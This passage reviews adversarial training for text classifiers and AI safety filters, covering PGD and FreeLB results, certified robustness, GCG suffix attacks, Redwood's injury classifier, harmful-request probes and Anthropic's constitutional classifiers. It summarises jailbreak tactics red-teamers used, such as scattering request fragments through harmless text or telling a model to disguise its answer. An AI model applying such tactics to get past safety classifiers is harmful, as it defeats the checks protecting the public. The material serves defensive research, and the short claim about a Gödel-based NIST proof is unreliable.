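FreeLB is in effect a gentler form of PGD training. It averages the losses over the k steps of the attack, so the loss increase from the first step counts fully and the increase from the last counts only 1/k. If five steps each raise the loss by the same amount, PGD adds five times that amount to the training loss and FreeLB adds three times.

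The table shows BERT-base's results on SST-2. TextFooler replaces words with similar ones, TextBugger can also alter characters, and AdvGLUE is a fixed set of adversarial sentences.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | On AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.32% | 8.14% | 26.83% | 31.32% |
| TRADES | 87.19% | 9.46% | 29.53% | 30.99% |
| FreeLB | 92.20% | 9.98% | 34.06% | 30.13% |
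| PGD | 89.11% | 12.96% | 32.22% | 39.13% |
| PGD with learned step weights | 88.99% | 16.06% | 35.68% | 43.44% |

The test set has 872 sentences, so the classifier trained with PGD got 28 more of them wrong without an attack and 42 more right under TextFooler. The last row is the method that Zhu, Liu and colleagues propose, which learns during training how much each attack step should count. It adds three points under TextFooler with almost no further loss of clean accuracy, but the attack still fools the classifier on most sentences. PGD training worked better on AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic, where it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 20.5% to 37.2% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

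### Words that an attacker can really use

Training on real word substitutions helped far more. When Zhu, Liu and colleagues added sentences altered by TextFooler to the training data, their method's accuracy on SST-2 rose from 16.06% to 52.5% under TextFooler and from 88.99% to 92.7% on clean text. The test favoured this training because both used the same attack. The researchers warn that existing attacks share lists of substitute words, so even a test with a different attack could overstate the benefit.

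A training set can hold only a tiny share of the texts an attacker can make by substituting words. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) let an attacker replace every word in a text with any of up to eight similar words, provided the result stayed plausible according to a language model. The median IMDB film review had 10³¹ possible versions, and the review with the most had 10²⁷¹.

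Their solution is to bound the effect of all the substitutions at once. Suppose a simple classifier adds up one score per word and labels a review positive if the total is above zero.

| Word | Score | Allowed substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| made | 0.3 | delivered (−0.1) |
| best | 1.2 | better (0.4), finest (1.0) |
| films | 0.1 | movies (0.0) |

The original total is 1.6. Taking the lowest score in each row gives −0.1 + 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.3, which is still positive, so no combination can change the answer. This takes seven lookups and covers 12 versions. For 100 words with eight substitutes each, it would take 900 lookups and cover about 10⁹⁵ versions.

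A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each number, Jia and colleagues record the lowest and highest value among the allowed words, which gives a box around their embeddings. They then use interval bounds to track the boxes through the network. A box can also contain points that match none of the allowed words. For example, if two words have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), their box includes (1, 1). A trainable layer therefore adjusts the embeddings before the program computes the boxes, so that training can make the boxes tighter. The training loss has the same form as in interval bound propagation for images.

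The table gives accuracy on texts with adversarially chosen substitutions. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Training | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 41% |
| With randomly substituted words added | 35% | 71% |
| With bounds | 75% | 75% |

Bounds helped much more on the reviews than on SNLI. This is probably because the attacker could change only one short sentence in SNLI, so the added examples covered more of the possible changes.

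These 2019 networks were small. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds become too loose to use on a network as deep as BERT. Its own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. In the same comparison, SAFER, an earlier method that takes a vote over copies of the text with randomly substituted words, gained some robustness, but its accuracy on clean text fell from 96% to 82%. None of these certificates covers a new sentence or a complete rewording.

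### Attack, retrain and repeat

A spammer can try to get an email past a filter by adding nonsense to the end, which leaves the advertisement intact. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues studied this kind of attack on classifiers built from two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends ten tokens and uses the classifier's gradients to choose replacements for them one at a time.

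In each training round, the program attacked the current classifier and added 200 altered texts to a growing pool. It then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, a mixture of clean texts and texts from the pool. It favoured recent attacks and those with a high loss. It also strengthened the attack from round to round, because a fixed attack soon stopped finding failures.

On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Accuracy on unaltered text usually held steady or improved. The attack also tried to get harmless emails blocked, so the classifiers could not have resisted it just by labeling every email with a nonsensical ending as spam.

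Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. The attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model on nearly every IMDB review and against the largest on fewer than 20%, but on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, though each round took more computation.

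The training protected best against attacks similar to the one it used. Classifiers trained on GCG suffixes also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that needs no gradients. When the adversarial tokens were inserted nine tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size, although the researchers ran this compute-intensive test only once per model.

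Howe and colleagues also compared the computation used by attackers and defenders. When they doubled the computation for adversarial training at a fixed model size, the attacker needed more computation to keep a 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. If that trend continued, attacking would eventually require more computation than defending, but it did not at any size they tested.

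### A filter for injuries

GCG can run automatically because the nonsense it appends doesn't change the correct label. When an attacker can rewrite the text freely, someone has to judge whether the new version is still forbidden. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) hired people to write the attacks and judge them. Their system took three sentences from a story and generated the next one, and a classifier with 304 million weights blocked any continuation in which a character was injured.

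The researchers trained an initial classifier on labelled story excerpts, then improved it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier still scored as safe. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's injury score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The three rounds supplied about 19,000 training examples, and the researchers removed an equal number of ordinary examples to keep the total constant.

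With the tool, the average time to find a failure rose from 13 minutes against the first classifier to 26 minutes against the last. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44 (uncertainty range 31 to 67).

The researchers also measured false positives at a nearly fixed detection rate, which is the most useful way to express a filter's loss of accuracy. They tested each version on 100,033 new passages, 2,447 of which described injuries.

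| Training data | Injuries missed | Harmless passages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 2 | 25.5% |
| With handwritten attacks | 3 | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% |
| With tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 24.5% |

The first and last classifiers both caught 99.9% of the injuries, and the last one blocked slightly fewer harmless passages. Adversarial training therefore did not visibly reduce accuracy on ordinary data. It did not visibly improve injury detection there either, but each classifier missed only two or three injuries, too few for the test to detect a small improvement. Two misses would be unsurprising if the expected number were anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.

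The researchers lowered the decision threshold until the filter blocked anything with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2%. The resulting false positive rate of 25% was acceptable because the generator could try another sentence, and human judges rated the filtered stories about as highly as the unfiltered ones. The same rate would be intolerable for a filter on people's own messages.

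Much of the classifier's robustness came from that threshold. Redwood Research's later reassessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, reported that with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would pass more than 99% of held-out rewrites made with the tool, although most contained injuries. Even at the strict threshold, one researcher needed only about 40 minutes to get the classifier to pass a sentence in which a man's eyes exploded and he died at once.

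Redwood Research concluded that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. The group suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. Many contractors had repeated one simple tactic, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. Search times did double, but perhaps because the old tactics had stopped working, with little improvement against new ones. The group proposed retraining after each of many small batches of attacks, as Howe's program did, so that contractors would have to keep finding new tactics.

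### Programs that must still run

Malware detectors have a similar problem, but attackers are more constrained because an altered program must still run and do its damage. Many detectors reduce a program to a list of features, such as the system functions it calls. Adversarial training can change those features directly, which takes much less work than rewriting programs, but many of the resulting lists don't correspond to any working program.

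Suppose a malware detector uses two features: whether a program encrypts the user's files, and how many harmless-looking functions it calls. Ransomware can add harmless calls but can't give up the encryption. If the simulated attacker in training can change both features freely, the detector learns to rely less on encryption and loses accuracy to defend against an attack that nobody can carry out.

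In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) tested whether training malicious-PDF detectors against changes to a file's extracted features would protect them against real altered files. The training gave limited protection to detectors that used a document's structure, but it worked for detectors that used its content. Both kinds of detector were better protected when the training attack could not change the features that the malware needs to function.

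Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) found similarly mixed results for text, malware and botnet traffic in *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Training on unrealistic adversarial examples sometimes protected classifiers as well as training on realistic ones, and sometimes hardly helped. Without tests on working programs, feature-level robustness is therefore weak evidence that a malware detector will resist real attacks.

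### Detectors that learn the phrasing

The telltale signs in the injury project illustrate a broader problem, in which a classifier learns features that happen to accompany a class instead of the ones that define it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found this problem in probes that detect harmful requests. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. Probes require little extra computation because the model produces these numbers anyway.

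The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same collections as their training data. Wang and colleagues then tested them on other collections. The probes in this table were trained on harmless prompts from the Alpaca collection and harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval.

| Language model | Harmful prompts caught, HarmBench | Harmful prompts caught, AdvBench | Harmless prompts flagged, Dolly |
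|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.0% | 36.2% | 12.4% |

The Llama probe flagged harmless prompts from Dolly slightly more often than harmful ones from HarmBench. At that threshold, the probe was no better than blocking one prompt in seven at random.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making "a bread". Across three language models, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. Most of the false alarms disappeared when GPT-4o rephrased the prompts. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B trained with AdvBench, the false positive rate fell from 79.4% to 4.0%. The rephrasing may also have removed some awkward wording, but the result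 is consistent with a probe that responds mainly to the form of a request.

Single words also affected the probes' results. On harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, their false positive rate was between 40% and 80%. A much older kind of classifier that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on familiar data. But when the researchers asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four collections.

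One possible remedy is to match each harmful training prompt with a harmless one in the same form, so that phrasing no longer predicts the label. Adding harmless prompts that contain alarming words could keep vocabulary from predicting it too. Wang and colleagues identified the problem but did not retrain probes on such data, so their experiments don't show how much it would help. Based on the injury project, one risk is that examples made by a single method can share a new telltale sign.

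### Random endings as training data

Training can make a classifier less sensitive to one surface feature, nonsense added at the end of a prompt. In *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024) built Adversarial Prompt Shield, a classifier with 66 million weights that blocks unsafe prompts before they reach a language model. For one version, they added copies of the training examples with random strings at the end. For another, they also used endings generated by a one-step form of GCG.

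The table shows performance as F1 scores, averaged over several collections of prompts and conversations. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe.

| Classifier | F1, ordinary text | F1, random endings added |
|---|---|---|
| Existing safety classifier (BAD) | 70.5 | 47.2 |
| Prompt Shield without added noise | 73.9 | 60.4 |
| Prompt Shield with random endings | 73.5 | 73.4 |
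| Prompt Shield with one-step GCG endings | 73.4 | 73.2 |

The score on ordinary text fell by half a point or less on average, though each row comes from a single training run. The drop was larger in one part of the data, the single messages that people had written to fool an earlier classifier, where random endings lowered the score from 82.2 to 76.5.

F1 can also stay the same when the false positive rate changes. Suppose a test has 100 unsafe prompts and 900 safe ones. A detector that catches 70 of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 20 of the safe ones has an F1 of about 74, and so does one that catches 90 and wrongly flags 54. Their false positive rates are 2.2% and 6%. The published F1 scores therefore aren't enough to tell whether the noise-trained classifiers blocked more harmless users at the same detection rate.

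Kim and colleagues then used full GCG endings to try to make three language models answer harmful requests. Without a classifier, the attack succeeded on 25.0% to 44.9% of prompts. The classifier trained with random endings reduced this to 1.3% to 1.9%, and the one trained with one-step endings reduced it to zero. Producing a random ending took less than a tenth of a second, compared with one to two minutes for a full GCG ending.

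In this test, the attacker optimised the endings against the language model, not the classifier in front of it. Such endings are little more than noise to the classifier, which had been trained on noise. Howe and colleagues ran a harder test on their spam filters, in which the attacker targeted the classifier itself. After training on random endings, small models still failed on up to three quarters of GCG attacks, down from more than 95%, and larger models improved less.

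## Evidence from classifiers in service

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published two accounts of the classifiers it develops to stop those models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The attackers write jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They have no perturbation budget and can type anything. Robustness is therefore measured in hours of human effort, and the drawbacks in harmless requests refused and extra computation. Anthropic's staff wrote both accounts, the first with a few outside co-authors, so the evidence comes mainly from the company that built the defence.

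### Training data made from a list of rules

The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and common medicines. The classifiers are trained in five steps.

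1. A language model without safety training writes requests on every listed subject, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model filters out any refusals.
2. A program translates and paraphrases these texts and wraps them in known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination.
3. The developers give a language model descriptions of known techniques and ask it to invent new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several turns.
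4. They add ordinary harmless requests and answers, collected from contractors, to keep false positives down.
5. They fine-tune two language models on the result, one to judge the user's request and one to judge the answer.

PGD training generates new attacks against the current network for every batch. For this classifier, most of the attacks come from descriptions of what has worked before, and the developers revise the rules and data when tests expose a weakness. The permitted list also includes harmless subjects that share words with the forbidden ones, such as purifying natural gas. This should make it harder for the classifier to rely on vocabulary alone, which the laboratory probes in the previous section did.

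The answer classifier gives a new score after every token, so that the program can cut off a harmful answer while the model is still writing it. Its loss is

λ · L_text + Σₜ CE(y, pₜ)

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier close to a normal language model, and λ is its weight. The label y says whether the whole answer is harmful, and pₜ is the estimated probability of harm after t tokens. Training starts with pₜ equal to the current score, sₜ, and gradually replaces it with the highest score so far:

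pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training because one score above the threshold ends the answer for good, so a brief false alarm does as much damage as a long one. For a harmless answer with three tokens scored 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the summed cross-entropy is 1.53 when ω is 0 and 2.51 when ω is 1, because the 0.7 then counts twice. Sharma and colleagues avoid using the maximum from the start because only the highest-scoring token would receive a gradient, which can make training unstable.

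### Robust in one version, affordable in another

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, a practice called red-teaming, and offered up to $15,000 for each successful report. About 183 participated actively and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% range 3,242 to 7,417). They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports contained one, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

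That version also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a public service. Sharma and colleagues then built another version with a much longer permitted list, smaller models and new thresholds. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. These figures are usually quoted alongside the thousands of hours of red-teaming, but the red-teamers never attacked this version. The researchers tested its robustness with automated attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions, and the attacks' success rate fell from 86% to under 5%.

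The 0.38-point increase in refusals is also a rough estimate. It comes from 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 points. It also applies only to a classifier for chemical weapons. When the researchers used the improved method with the broader rules of the red-teamed version, the resulting classifier refused about 1.74% of traffic.

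A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported how a usable version held up under human attack. The test used a previous-generation system set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks, each of which worked on more than five of eight questions. Four worked on all eight, and finding one of those took 27 hours on average. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the 2025 test, evidently in part because the classifier refused nearly half of all requests.

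Some attackers scattered fragments of a request through harmless text. Others told the model to disguise its answer, which the answer classifier then judged without seeing the request. Such tricks can also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. This loss offers some protection, but the large gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers can find tricks that weaken the model less.

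### Three changes to the system

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with a single one, which they call an exchange classifier, that reads the request and the answer together. It took 50% more compute to run, so they next put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it, which examined all the traffic and passed on about 10%. In the final system, a probe on the guarded model's activations does the first screening with almost no extra compute.

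The probe's loss deals with a problem that also affects the answer classifier. The label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge unfinished ones, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's logits over 16 tokens at a time, then give each position in the text the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z)

where zₜ is the averaged logit at position t. Consider an exchange with just two positions, one that looks harmless (z = −4) and one that looks harmful (z = 3).

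| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Harmless | 1.53 | 3.05 |

Equal weights would heavily penalise the probe for not raising an alarm before anything harmful had appeared. The new weights remove nearly all of that penalty and double the penalty for a false alarm.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all by people whose attempts had never been used in training. The attack success rate was about 1.4%, almost as low as that of a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. This is better than the laboratory probes did on unfamiliar prompts, though the attackers all came from the same kind of programme. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

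In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted average of their logits. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing it. The table compares all four systems, with the last generation's computation set to 100.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Live traffic refused | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
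| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. If the previous generation's overhead was close to the 23.7% reported in 2025, the final system adds less than 1%.

The fall in refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues suggest. They compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05%, measured in a month-long trial on live traffic in December 2025, with the 0.38% from 2025. But they also measured a rate of only 0.073% for the previous generation, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

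The evidence that the final system is more robust than its predecessors is weak. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. This is better evidence that reading the request and the answer together helps, but the comparison has no proper control group. The systems guarded different Claude models, the questions and rewards changed between rounds, and nobody assigned attackers to systems at random.

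A red team can also miss what a more determined attacker finds. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside it found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. The 2025 programme paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, and stopped paying for extra detail once an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But it helped participants by telling them which of their answers had passed, which a real attacker without expertise would struggle to judge.

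In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, an automated label-only attack that succeeded against such classifiers but generated many flagged queries. The institute concluded that operators also need monitoring across queries. Other successful attacks may exist unpublished, since anyone using a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic also withholds some details of its defences for security.

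### A refusal rate is not a loss of accuracy

The 0.05% figure measures something different from the loss of clean accuracy in adversarially trained image networks, which can easily reach ten points. The smaller number therefore doesn't by itself show that a classifier avoids the trade-off.

Nearly all the requests that a weapons classifier screens have nothing to do with weapons. If one request in 10,000 is forbidden, a filter that blocks nothing is 99.99% accurate, making it more accurate than any filter that wrongly refuses 0.05% of requests. Image benchmarks don't have this large share of easy cases, because every picture requires a choice between ten or a thousand classes.

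The average also obscures which users are wrongly refused most often. If 1% of requests are about chemistry, and the filter wrongly refuses 5% of those and no others, the overall rate is 0.05%, but the rate for chemistry requests is a hundred times higher. Sharma and colleagues report that false positives increased more noticeably on chemistry questions.

The refusal rate is also partly a matter of choice, because the operator sets the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues tuned their classifiers to refuse a fixed share of WildChat conversations. If robust training makes a classifier less accurate, the operator can hold refusals at 0.1% and accept more missed requests instead. An image classifier with ten classes has no such threshold to adjust. (Some refusals are correct, too, so 0.05% is a ceiling on the share of traffic wrongly refused.)

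A fair comparison would train the same classifier with and without the attack data, set both versions to the same false positive rate, and count the forbidden requests each one misses. Sharma and colleagues came close to this by holding false positives fixed while varying the number of ways the program altered the training texts. Detection generally improved as that number grew, but they were measuring detection of jailbreak attempts, so the experiment can't show whether the classifier became worse at catching plainly worded forbidden requests. Detection of those requests is the nearest equivalent of clean accuracy on the forbidden class.

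### Retraining under a false-positive budget

Developers of these detectors usually decide in advance how many false alarms they will tolerate. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on wrongful refusals. The refusal rate could rise by at most 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations, could not exceed 5% on single-turn ones, and could rise by at most 5 points on prompts designed to reveal excessive refusals.

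SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, describes a classifier that must meet a limit on false positives every time it is retrained. Automated agents keep attacking the live classifier with new prompts. Confirmed misses go into the training data, together with legitimate prompts that the classifier wrongly blocked. The new model ships only if it catches at least as large a share of harmful prompts as the old one and stays within the false-positive limit.

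Suppose the current model catches 92% of test attacks and flags 0.10% of harmless prompts, and the budget for such false alarms is 0.15%. A candidate that catches 96% but flags 0.30% would not ship, nor would one that flags only 0.05% but catches 90%. A candidate that catches 93% and flags 0.12% would ship, even though it flags slightly more than the current model. The trade-off between detection and false alarms remains, but the rule stops the operator from unknowingly accepting more false alarms in exchange for robustness.

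Enforcing such a low limit on false positives takes many harmless test prompts. At a true rate of 0.10%, a sample of 5,000 prompts contains five false positives on average, and anything from one to ten would be unsurprising. With a sample that small, the candidate at 0.12% and the rejected one at 0.30% could produce the same count. With 100,000 prompts, the expected counts are 120 and 300, which are easy to tell apart.

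A classifier that catches known attacks may still miss the new ones that attackers look for. It may also learn the style of the automated agents, as Redwood Research's injury filter probably learned the style of its contractors. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing each type of attack separately, because a new version of a classifier can improve overall but become much weaker against one type. They also found that training on poor generated attacks may make a classifier worse, so developers should first check that each attack works on an unguarded model.

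The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) favours regular updates of this kind as a general approach to security. In June 2026 it announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems (NIST, 2026).

### Why a firm might not train against hard attacks

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 Microsoft survey that found concern about adversarial attacks in industry. Such concern doesn't necessarily lead firms to use adversarial training, and Eykholt and colleagues think researchers are partly to blame, because published attacks assume so much about the attacker's access that practitioners find the warnings hard to accept.

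One example from Eykholt and colleagues is an attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who has the detector's weights and knows which records other staff have opened. With complete knowledge of the access logs, the attacker hides the target request 77% of the time and the extra requests made as cover 100% of the time. With partial knowledge, those figures fall to 70% and 25%. Even partial knowledge could cover about 24,700 requests in a week, while Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140. An attacker with that much access would probably need help from the hospital's technical staff, who could bypass the detector.

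Eykholt and colleagues conclude that defenders should protect the whole system, for instance by restricting access and watching for the unusual queries that an attacker needs to make. In contrast, all 31 defences against evasion in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely known software library, filter the inputs or change the model. Their argument supports adding other defences more strongly than it supports leaving the model as it is. They themselves call adversarial training the simplest way to measurably improve a model's accuracy under attack.

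Official guidance is also mixed. In the March 2025 edition of its guide to attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as three kinds of defence that have proved resilient. It warns that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data and takes a lot of computation, and it describes designing models that resist evasion without losing accuracy as an open problem. Vassilev, a NIST researcher, goes further in a slide presentation, stating that no system can maximise both accuracy and robustness, so organisations must set priorities. That claim is more general than the theorems support, since they prove a conflict only for particular kinds of data.

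On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks against AI agents. NIST is taking comments until December 18.

The 2025 guide also describes attacks on systems in use, and most of them are crude. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Adversarial training at 8/255 doesn't cover such changes, because they alter many pixels by far more than that.

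A firm that sees only attacks like these has little reason to give up several points of accuracy for protection against PGD. But the phishing sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. It would have missed any attack that made the detector misclassify a page with high confidence, so the lack of sophisticated attacks in the sample doesn't show that nobody was using them.
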